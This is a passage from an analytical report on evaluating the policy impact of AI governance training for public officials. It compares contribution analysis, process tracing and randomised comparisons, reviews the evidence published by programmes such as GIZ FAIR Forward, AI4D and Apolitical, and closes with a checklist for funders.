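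The weakness of a harvest is that it collects only successes. At the 24 regulators, it would find nine audit requirements, with two trained officials behind each. The other 15 regulators also had two trained officials each, so the officials' presence doesn't show that the course led to the requirements. An evaluator who searches the nine adopted texts for traces of the course is also quite likely to find one by luck. If each text had a 5% chance of containing the checklist without the course's influence, the chance that at least one of the nine would contain it is 37%. A report that describes only that regulator omits the evidence from the eight texts without the checklist.

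Hopkins counts the absence of change as an outcome worth investigating. The organisers could therefore randomly choose two of the nine regulators that adopted the requirement and two of the 15 that didn't, and trace the decision at all four. If trained officials at a regulator that didn't adopt it had also written a good draft, something else explains the difference, perhaps the director or the scandal.

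### A World Bank report and a country's reform

Beach and Raimondo describe an evaluation that used process tracing. Raimondo works for the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, the unit that studied the Bank's training in 2008. The evaluation asked whether a major diagnostic report by the Bank, together with about four years of discussions around it, had influenced reform in a middle-income country. They don't name the country because it is sensitive about outside interference. A report with years of follow-up differs from a five-day course, but in both cases the evaluator has to work out whether the work influenced policy.

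The evaluators began with a timeline of protests, speeches, parliamentary decisions and reports. They then identified three obstacles to the Bank's ideas: policymakers did not recognise that the country's development model was in trouble, they lacked a diagnosis, and nobody had turned a diagnosis into policy. A favourable ranking helped with the first obstacle. The country compared well with its neighbours when the Bank counted skills and institutions as national wealth, and the authorities began to discuss how to make better use of both.

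Early evidence suggested that a domestic think tank, rather than the Bank, had shaped the reforms. The evaluators compared successive drafts to see who had proposed each idea first. Many ideas in the think tank's report had appeared in the Bank's early drafts but not in the think tank's earlier work. Bank staff also recalled meeting the think tank about once a month. The evaluators concluded that the Bank had also influenced the reforms through the think tank.

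The head of state also cited the Bank in an official speech and described some of the problems it had identified. The evaluators considered this strong confirmation because they hadn't expected him to credit an outsider. The country's final reform document, adopted a few years after the diagnostic report, drew on the report's conclusions.

However, the evaluators tried many times to interview the national officials and never succeeded. The think tank sent only a short written statement, which was vague on most points, and Bank staff were recalling events from several years before. The evaluators had expected that people who felt heard would come to see the Bank's ideas as their own, but they found no evidence of this at the think tank. They had also picked the case as a likely success.

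They concluded that the Bank's work "very probably" influenced the reform in the way they had theorised, although they had started out rather sceptical. The comparison of texts is good evidence that ideas in the reform document came from the Bank, but weaker evidence that the government would have chosen differently without them. A leader who has already decided on a reform may cite an international body to make it look respectable. Only the officials who couldn't be reached would know whether that happened here.

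A second evaluation ran into the same difficulty. In October 2014, the Uganda Wildlife Authority decided to double the amount that local communities receive from each mountain gorilla permit, from $5 to $10. *Influencing policy change in Uganda*, from the London research institute IIED, describes how an internal team examined whether a network of conservation groups had influenced the decision. The network's research had worried the authority by linking illegal activity in the park to anger over how the authority shared its revenue. But the price of a permit had just gone up, so communities were already pressing for more money, and one member of the network also belonged to the authority. Befani, who advised the team, said its confidence in parts of the claim that the network had influence was "not very high" because the team couldn't talk to people who might have had stronger evidence.

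Both cases suggest that organisers should arrange access early. The AI audit course could admit a regulator's staff only if its heads of supervision and legal affairs agree to be interviewed at month 18, whatever the regulator decides.

### Can contribution analysis find that a course failed?

Ton wants commissioners to replace "impact evaluation" with "contribution analysis" in most of their terms of reference. He argues that evaluators who concentrate on a programme's net effect learn too little about how change happens, and that a programme's support usually works together with what others are already doing. One of his examples is a Dutch programme that financed advocacy groups. To be safe, most groups reported how many laws and rules they had changed. Jelmer Kamstra of the Dutch government's evaluation office told a meeting that he would rather have read how their strategies developed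 and what obstacles they met, because that would have helped him design the next phase.

Without the count in the decision log, a sponsor could read two excellent stories and never learn that most of the regulators did nothing. Ton finds this sort of record uninformative, and he is right that a count of nine adoptions out of 24 doesn't show how to improve the course.

Critics object that contribution analysis tends to confirm what the programme hoped for. The evaluator starts from the programme's theory, often with help from the people who wrote it, and revises it when the evidence doesn't fit. The World Bank's evaluators present this as a strength. They say the initial theory is not a hypothesis to test, and that by the end it has become the "explanation of change". But an evaluator who keeps revising will eventually have a theory that fits, and that theory is likely to give the programme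 a part in the change.

Practitioners acknowledge this risk. Hopkins is particularly concerned about confirmation bias, and reports that evaluators rarely have the resources to investigate more than a handful of rival explanations in depth. By the time the evaluator has a first draft of the story, everyone involved may be tired and inclined to accept it. Hopkins suggests giving a different team member the job of "bias detector" at each session.

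In five evaluations of advocacy, Hopkins's teams never followed the six steps in order or completed them all in full. She explains that an important interviewee may be free only after most of the analysis is done, and that contract delays may force a team to hold its first interviews before it has a working theory of change. In Germany, coalition talks made it impossible to interview a member of parliament, so the team had to soften its findings. Hopkins reports that when she asked an audience at the UK Evaluation Society's 2019 conference whether anyone had completed all the steps in order, nobody raised a hand.

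An evaluator can change the order without harm but can't skip the search for rival explanations, because the conclusion depends on it. Process tracing helps here. Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2017), in *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, argue that explicit criteria for collecting and weighing evidence reduce confirmation bias. An evaluator can also revise a theory honestly, as long as they test the new version against evidence they didn't use to revise it. If the old draft at Regulator A suggests that the course improved the requirement without prompting it, the evaluator can predict that the checklist first appears in a version saved after the course, and then check.

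Comparing results with and without a programme can work when the outcome is a policy. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues made such a comparison with Brazilian mayors and learned how many more municipalities adopted a policy because of a briefing. The method fails when there is only one parliament to study. Supporters of process tracing sometimes claim more than this. *Clearing the fog* (Befani, D'Errico and colleagues, 2016) describes a "broad consensus" that such comparisons can't capture the complexity of a policy change. But process tracing "cannot estimate the net effect of an intervention", as IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* acknowledges, so a sponsor who replaced every impact evaluation with a contribution analysis could not learn how many adoptions depended on the course.

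The two approaches work well together. Suppose the organisers had drawn lots for places on the course, and five of the 12 trained regulators and two of the 12 waiting ones had adopted the audit requirement. That result is inconclusive, but the evaluator can trace all seven decisions. The two waiting regulators are the most instructive, because they show how a board can adopt the requirement without the course. If both acted after the scandal and copied the neighbour's manual, the evaluator should check carefully whether the five trained regulators did the same.

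### What a good contribution analysis should contain

Two publications from 2026 set out what evaluators should expect of contribution analysis. In March, the World Bank published *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice*, which Ton and three other specialists wrote after workshops with experienced practitioners. It responds to uncertainty, including within the Bank, about what the method involves and how to judge its quality. An internal assessment had found that the Bank's evaluators used it too little or inconsistently. The most useful advice for an evaluator of training is to explain how the change came about before explaining the programme's part in it. The Bank's evaluators also want people affected by a programme to help define the theory and refine the claims. At Regulator A, that should include lenders and somebody who opposed the requirement, since the organisers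 and their former participants would be inclined to favour the programme.

Nielsen and Lemire reviewed 53 publications on contribution analysis, 20 of them by Mayne himself. They repeat another scholar's suspicion that some evaluations are contribution analyses in name only. One study they list applied the method to capacity building in public administration and found it useful, but another, on UNESCO prizes, judged it not yet a rigorous way to evaluate impact. Nielsen and Lemire propose quality standards under eight headings. Among other things, an evaluator should identify the most important rival explanations, give reasons for choosing which links to test, and test the rival explanations as systematically as the programme's own theory. *Quality of Evidence Rubrics* (2023) offers eight criteria for grading individual pieces of evidence, designed for causal claims about a single case.

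Nielsen and Lemire's proposed standards require the steps to be "described and followed", while the World Bank considers it a mark of quality to use them flexibly and repeatedly. Given Hopkins's experience, flexibility is more realistic, but it makes a missing step harder for a reader to notice. A dated record of what the evaluator did, and in what order, would largely solve this.

Nielsen and Lemire call their standards tentative. They searched ten evaluation journals and left out unpublished reports, where most evaluations of training are likely to be. Both publications come from people who have spent years developing or promoting contribution analysis, and neither provides evidence that evaluations which meet the standards reach correct conclusions more often. Evaluators could test this by tracing decisions from a large randomised trial without being told which institutions had received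 the training. Sponsors could then judge how far to trust a contribution story by how often the evaluators credited the course at institutions that never had it.

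## How far AI governance programmes measure their effects

Organisations that train officials in AI rarely publish enough for anyone to apply these methods to their results. The Pakistani AI workshops are an exception, because researchers measured their effect on budgets. The table covers five other programmes, from a four-day course for 30 people to training with more than 250,000 participants. Only GIZ, the German government's development agency, links its work to specific national policies, and it both trained officials and advised the ministries that wrote those policies.

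| Programme | People reached | Highest Kirkpatrick level measured | Comparison group | Policy decision with a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InnovateUS, United States | Over 250,000 | Learning, as confidence | None described | None named |
| Government AI Campus, Apolitical | 62,000 enrolled | Reaction | None described | None that resulted from a course |
| UNESCO–Oxford course, Kenya | Target of 20,000 by 2027 | None, but officials describe changes at work | None described | None named |
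| ITU–UNESCO training, Nairobi | 30 | None, but participants describe what they learned | None described | None named |
| FAIR Forward, GIZ | 256,000, including 23 on a policy course in Indonesia | Behaviour and results, by asking people to confirm them | None described | National AI strategies, after advice as well as training |

Quotations from satisfied participants don't count as measurement in this table, because organisers choose whom to quote and readers can't tell what the other participants would have said.

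### What the large numbers count

InnovateUS trains public servants in the United States. In October 2026, Reboot Democracy published *From Curiosity to Capability*, an article about InnovateUS's first research report. Its headline refers to training 250,000 public servants "on AI", but the courses also covered human-centred design and data analysis, so fewer people may have studied AI. Lee Rainie and Gregory Porumbescu, who wrote the article, call the findings on confidence encouraging and say the next thing to study is the effect on everyday work and public services. According to The Living Library, InnovateUS's research plan starts with what public servants can already do and follows them from learning to impact.

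That plan is sensible, but it is mostly about using AI, for example whether a new tool changes how a caseworker does the job. The largest trial of training, on JudgeGPT, was also about using AI. Rainie and Porumbescu's statement that "we know far more about governing AI than about governing with it" may therefore be true of laws and principles, but it isn't true of training.

Apolitical, an online learning platform for governments, reports in *The Government AI Campus In Action* (2025) that its Campus reached 100,000 public servants in two years. This figure includes everyone who visited the site and opened Campus material. About 62,000 people enrolled in a course, and on average they rated their likelihood of recommending it at 8.6 out of 10, which measures their reaction to the course.

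Apolitical relies on stories for anything beyond participants' reactions. In one, a Belgian official's colleagues have "talked about" a search tool for public services, which isn't yet on any institution's agenda. In another, Edward Kipkalya, who works for a Kenyan foundation, took a course and then ran sessions for young public servants. The headline quotes him as saying that at least half of them changed their perspective, but the text below it gives 40%. Both figures refer to a change in their view of AI, which many had feared would take over their roles.

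The strongest example of a government decision in Apolitical's report is the United Arab Emirates making one course mandatory for more than 54,000 federal employees. About half of those enrolled had finished it within two months. But this was a decision to buy training, so counting it as an effect of training would be as circular as using an index that gives countries credit for holding courses.

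Apolitical could measure more of its courses' effects with a tool it already has, the AI Readiness Check. Apolitical (2026) reports that 5,000 public servants completed this six-minute self-assessment in 2025. If participants took it before a course and again six months later, Apolitical could at least see whether their self-ratings changed. Adding a few questions with right and wrong answers would also test their knowledge.

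The ITU and UNESCO brought 30 people from 20 countries to Nairobi for training in May 2026. Two months later, the Joint SDG Fund's *Global Training in Kenya Strengthens Public Sector Leadership for AI* (2026) quoted several of them. Dania González, a legislator from El Salvador, said the training had given her insights "that I can apply in my legislative work". This is an intention, but it is unusually easy to follow up because bills and votes are normally public. After 18 months, the organisers could look up what she has proposed and ask her what part, if any, the course played in it.

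### GIZ's plan for measuring policy

GIZ ran FAIR Forward in Ghana, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa and Uganda from 2019 to 2026. *FAIR Forward Impact Report and Replication Kit* (Dubey, Salvi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the programme trained more than 256,000 people, about 99% of whom (254,127) were learners on its e-learning courses. GIZ also reports that over 165 million people benefit from better AI governance in Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda and South Africa. This figure is roughly the four countries' whole population, so it includes everyone who lives under a policy, whether or not any ministry has applied it.

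However, GIZ planned to measure more than attendance. One of its targets was for 52 out of 70 decision-makers to confirm, on the basis of case studies, that new policies reflected data protection, ethical standards, the potential of open AI resources or practical relevance. This goes further than asking participants if they enjoyed the course. But the target is easy to meet, because one of the four qualities is enough and almost any policy has some practical relevance. The target also doesn't require anyone to confirm that the policies would have been different without GIZ.

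GIZ comes closest to tracing a decision to a course in Indonesia, where 23 policymakers took a three-month programme on AI governance. Dubey and colleagues write that this "resulted in the foundation of an AI Taskforce", which has since helped to draft policies. To check this claim, an evaluator would need the dated order that set up the taskforce and a list of its members to compare with the 23 participants. If the ministry had already decided to create a taskforce and sent its future members on the course, the course can't have caused it, though it may have made the members better at their work.

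### Two programmes and the same strategies

AI for Development (AI4D) is a £63.6 million partnership between the British foreign ministry (FCDO) and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC). It mainly funds research laboratories and policy centres, so it isn't a training programme in the same sense as the five in the table, but it has published more about its influence on policy than they have.

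In *AI for Development* (2025), FCDO reviewed the first year of AI4D's current phase and counted 11 new policies or regulations "informed by AI4D evidence", exactly the target. In the same year, researchers with AI4D grants contributed to drafting national AI strategies in Senegal, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda and South Africa, and to the African Union's continental strategy.

GIZ also lists the strategies of Ghana and Kenya among its results. In Ghana, both programmes worked with the same university laboratory. FCDO reports that the laboratory's principal investigator contributed to the strategy, while GIZ says its own support enabled the laboratory to coordinate government, universities and donors. Both programmes may well have helped, but adding up their results would count Ghana's strategy twice and wouldn't show whether it would have come later or been weaker without either of them.

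An evaluator could learn more by comparing drafts, as the World Bank's evaluators did, and there should be plenty of them. GIZ's *Five FAIR Forward Products for replication & Replication Kit for AI Practitioners* (2026) describes a country whose strategy was first drafted in October 2022 and published in January 2025. The evaluator could check which ideas were added during those 27 months and whose papers or training materials had contained them earlier.

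In its review, FCDO also moved the count of policies from the programme's outcomes to its outputs, because of the "strong contribution of AI4D funds". This is a mistake, because classifying policies as outputs assumes that the programme caused them, which an evaluation should test.

The remaining policy outcome is the number of countries in Africa and Asia that improve their score on the Global Index on Responsible AI. AI4D's own milestones included releasing the first edition of that index, so the programme has helped produce the measure FCDO will use to judge it. FCDO expects scores to rise in the countries where AI4D works, but they may also rise in other countries, since many governments are writing AI policies. FCDO could easily compare the two groups of countries, because the index will already contain the data.

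### Have independent evaluators gone further?

A search found no independent evaluation of FAIR Forward, and GIZ states that it published its own figures "without any independent verification".

In *AI4D Africa Mid-Term Evaluation* (2023), IDRC invited bids to evaluate the first phase of AI4D. FCDO's review refers to an evaluation of that phase that IDRC commissioned from the consultancy Genesis Analytics in early 2024. Searches didn't turn up the Genesis Analytics report, so this section can't cover its methods or any findings on policy. The lessons FCDO draws from that evaluation and from the first year are mostly about management. They are that AI4D should connect its partners better, share more knowledge, communicate its impact and help people apply the principles of responsible AI in practice. None of them concerns whether a government would have decided differently without the programme.

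IDRC has also evaluated its cyber policy initiative, which is in a related field. In the final evaluation, which ran from September 2020 to July 2021, the intended users of the evaluation owned its design. According to IDRC, these users were staff of its own Networked Economies unit. This approach makes it more likely that somebody will act on the findings, but it is less suitable for convincing outsiders, because staff may prefer to ask how to improve a programme rather than whether it worked.

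More funding is coming for evaluation, though perhaps not for evaluating governance training. IDRC announced that it, FCDO, Community Jameel and Google.org have put more than 5 million Canadian dollars into an alliance that will study which AI tools are effective and who benefits. AI4D also lists a project to build evaluation into its own design. If either also tested training for regulators, it could provide the pooled evidence that no single course can produce.

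### One official's claim in Kitui County

The online course that UNESCO and the University of Oxford run for officials began in Kenya in November 2025, through the Kenya School of Government. *Kenya Accelerates Governance-Led AI Transformation* (2026), published on 2 March 2026 by a UN fund that helps pay for the course, quotes five participants. One of them, Ngele Marcs Kilonzo, a deputy director in the Kitui County government, reported having "strengthened ICT audit processes" by adding risk management and governance safeguards to digital projects.

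This is one of the more specific claims these programmes have published, and the county could check it against its own files. An evaluator would start by finding out what changed. Kilonzo may have begun asking harder questions during audits or drafted a new checklist, or the county may have approved a new procedure. Only the last would be a policy outcome. The change might also have nothing to do with AI, because an ICT audit covers all kinds of computer systems.

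At most four months passed between the launch of the course and the article. That is enough time to write a checklist but rather short for a county to approve a procedure, unless someone had started work on it earlier.

| What to establish | Evidence that would support the claim | Evidence that would defeat or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The process changed | Audit checklists from October 2025 and March 2026, with new questions in the later one | Two identical checklists |
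| The change covers AI | Questions about a system's training data, errors or human oversight | Questions only about passwords, backups and equipment |
| The county approved it | A signed instruction or committee minutes | Nothing beyond Kilonzo's own notes |
| It came after the course | Kilonzo's enrolment record and a later first draft | A draft from before enrolment with the same safeguards |
| The course contributed | Wording or a risk framework from the course materials | Wording from an auditor's recommendation or national guidance |
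| Somebody used it | An audit report on a real project that applies the new questions | Later audits that ignore them |

The evaluator should also talk to people who didn't take the course. The county's head of internal audit should know whether the procedure changed and who proposed it. A manager whose project was audited before and after the course could describe any difference. Kilonzo could explain why the change happened when it did, but shouldn't be the only source.

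Several rival causes are plausible. Kenya issued a national AI strategy in 2025, which may have prompted counties to review their procedures. An external auditor may have criticised Kitui's controls, or a digital project may have failed. Any of these could also have led Kilonzo to take the course.

The article is weak evidence that the course had an effect, even if everything Kilonzo said is accurate. Suppose that 500 Kenyan officials had finished the course by March, and that one in a hundred would have improved something similar at work around that time anyway. Even if the course had changed nothing, the organisers could expect to find five success stories, the same as the number of people the article quotes, and the chance of finding at least one would be over 99%. The real figures may be quite different, but this is why organisers should ask a random sample of participants and not only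 those with something to report.

Based on the published evidence, an evaluator should record the claim as a reported change at work and not grade it as a policy outcome. Checking it might take two days, mostly to request the two checklists and arrange interviews. If the county has approved the later version and it contains course material that wasn't in earlier drafts, the Kitui result would be better documented than any in the table at the start of this section.

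### Why measurement stops at attendance and confidence

Funders' targets are probably the main reason programmes don't do more to measure their effects. The Kenyan course has a target of reaching 20,000 officials by 2027. Apolitical wants to prepare a million public servants for AI, with support from Google.org and the Rockefeller Foundation. GIZ's targets included 16,000 people completing a course. Targets like these give a manager good reason to spend the next €10,000 on enrolling more people rather than on finding out what 24 regulators did after their training.

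Grants and reporting deadlines are also short compared with the time policy takes. Two of the four courses in Apolitical's July 2025 report had started only that April. The national strategy in GIZ's example took more than two years from first draft to release, so a grant that funds a course and a final report three months later ends too early to record a result like that. By the time a decision is made, the staff who ran the course may have moved to another project, and the officials who took it may have changed jobs.

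Some decisions are also confidential. A regulator may not want banks to know what its inspectors look for, or may not want to admit that it had no procedure before. This makes evidence harder to publish, but the regulator could still let an evaluator read the document on its premises and publish only the grade and the date.

An organisation that measures policy effects risks losing funding to competitors that don't. Suppose one organisation compares trained and untrained regulators and publishes an inconclusive result, while another reports a satisfaction score of 8.6 out of 10. The second has the more attractive grant application, even though the first has done much better work. The risk grows when money is tight. FCDO's directorate for global technology has £70 million for the three years from 2026/27, according to ICTworks, a website on technology in development, while AI4D alone is a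 £53 million commitment up to March 2029.

Funders can change most of this. They could hold back part of a grant until month 18 and pay it when the grantee delivers a complete decision log, whatever the log contains. They could also agree on one or two decisions that every course for regulators should track, so that small results can be combined. FCDO, IDRC, GIZ and the Gates Foundation already coordinate their AI for development spending through a funders' group, which would be a natural place to start.

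### Courses that don't aim at a decision

A general literacy course doesn't try to change any particular rule, so it would be unreasonable to call it a failure because no rule changed. Apolitical's introductory course, for example, teaches people in every kind of public job what AI can and can't do. Its audience mostly wants practical help: 2,757 people registered for events on using AI tools at work, compared with 845 for events on lessons in regulating AI.

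Such courses can still matter a great deal. Rainie and Porumbescu describe a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, who had no AI training and used ChatGPT to help draft a court report. The worker entered confidential details about a family and didn't notice that ChatGPT's text played down signs of danger. A basic course might have prevented these mistakes, but no decision log would have shown that it had.

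But the defence applies only to measuring policy decisions. Organisers can still be expected to measure learning and behaviour, which is easier for a literacy course than for most others because so many people take it. They could give a random sample of 400 officials a short case file containing personal details, ask them to summarise it with a chatbot, and count how many remove the details first and how many catch a planted error. If a government makes a course mandatory, it could draw lots to decide which departments start first and give the same exercise to those still waiting.

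The defence also fails when organisers claim effects beyond literacy. The article on the Kenyan course reports "a clear shift" towards treating digital transformation as a matter of governance, and describes privacy safeguards that shape how institutions introduce new tools. Five quotations can't support these claims about institutions.

### What programmes could do on their budgets

A small programme, such as the AI audit course for 48 officials in the table, can't run a convincing trial, but it can keep a decision log. A medium-sized programme can also allocate places by lottery. The one in the table trains officials from 50 regulators while another 50 wait 18 months. A large programme can detect effects of a realistic size, and the table's example uses the same design with 500 institutions.

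| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed budget | €65,000 | €500,000 | €5 million |
| Before the course | Decision log, knowledge test | The same, plus a lottery for places | The same, with an outside evaluator in charge of the lottery |
| Month 6 | Ask all 48 officials what they have used, with documents | The same, plus samples of work | Follow a random sample of 400 participants, by phone if necessary |
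| Month 18 | Collect documents for every entry in the log | The same for both groups, and trace six decisions | The same for both groups, and trace 20 decisions |
| Month 36 | Check which rules inspectors apply | The same | The same |
| Smallest detectable difference in adoption | No comparison group | About 22 points | About 10 points |
| Staff time | 15 days | 120 days | 600 days |
| Cost at €400 a day | €6,000 | €48,000 | €240,000 |
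| Share of budget | 9% | 10% | 5% |

These costs are illustrative and don't come from evaluators' quotes. The small budget is roughly what GIZ says a 20-week AI bootcamp for women and minoritised groups costs, including the venue and work placements. The two larger budgets and the daily rate are assumptions. An outside consultant might well charge €800 a day, which would double the shares to about 18%, 19% and 10%.

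The small programme's 15 days are nine for the log, three for writing and marking the test, and three for the follow-up at month 6. The larger programmes need about half a day per institution for the log. The table also includes five days for tracing each decision. GIZ estimates 18 to 20 hours for a small ethics check of an AI system. That check involves similar work with documents and interviews, but an evaluator tracing a decision also has to find old drafts and people who have changed jobs.

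An organiser who can spare only five days should spend them on the log, with a short call to each regulator before the course and another at month 18. The knowledge test is the next priority, because its results can improve the following course. Tracing decisions can wait until some have been made.

The Kenyan programme could use the design for medium-sized programmes. The Kenya School of Government could offer all 47 counties an extra module on auditing AI systems and draw lots to decide which 23 get it first. With so few counties, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 33 percentage points or more in the share that adopt an audit procedure. But the log would record Kitui's experience alongside that of the other 46 counties, including those where trained officials changed nothing and those that improved their audits without the module.

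### A checklist for reading an impact report

A funder can put these questions to any organisation that claims its training changed policy. If the organisation can't answer the fourth and fifth, the funder should treat the claim as unproven.

1. Does the number of people reached count visitors, enrolments or completed courses, and how many of them studied AI governance?
2. How many participants did the organisers ask about results, and how many answered?
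3. Did anyone test what participants learned, or only ask how confident they felt?
4. Which body took the decision, on what date, and where is the document?
5. How far had that decision already progressed on the day before the course?
6. Does another programme claim the same decision?
7. How many of the trained institutions changed nothing?
8. What did similar institutions without the training do over the same period?
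9. Who chose the success stories, and did anyone outside the programme check them?
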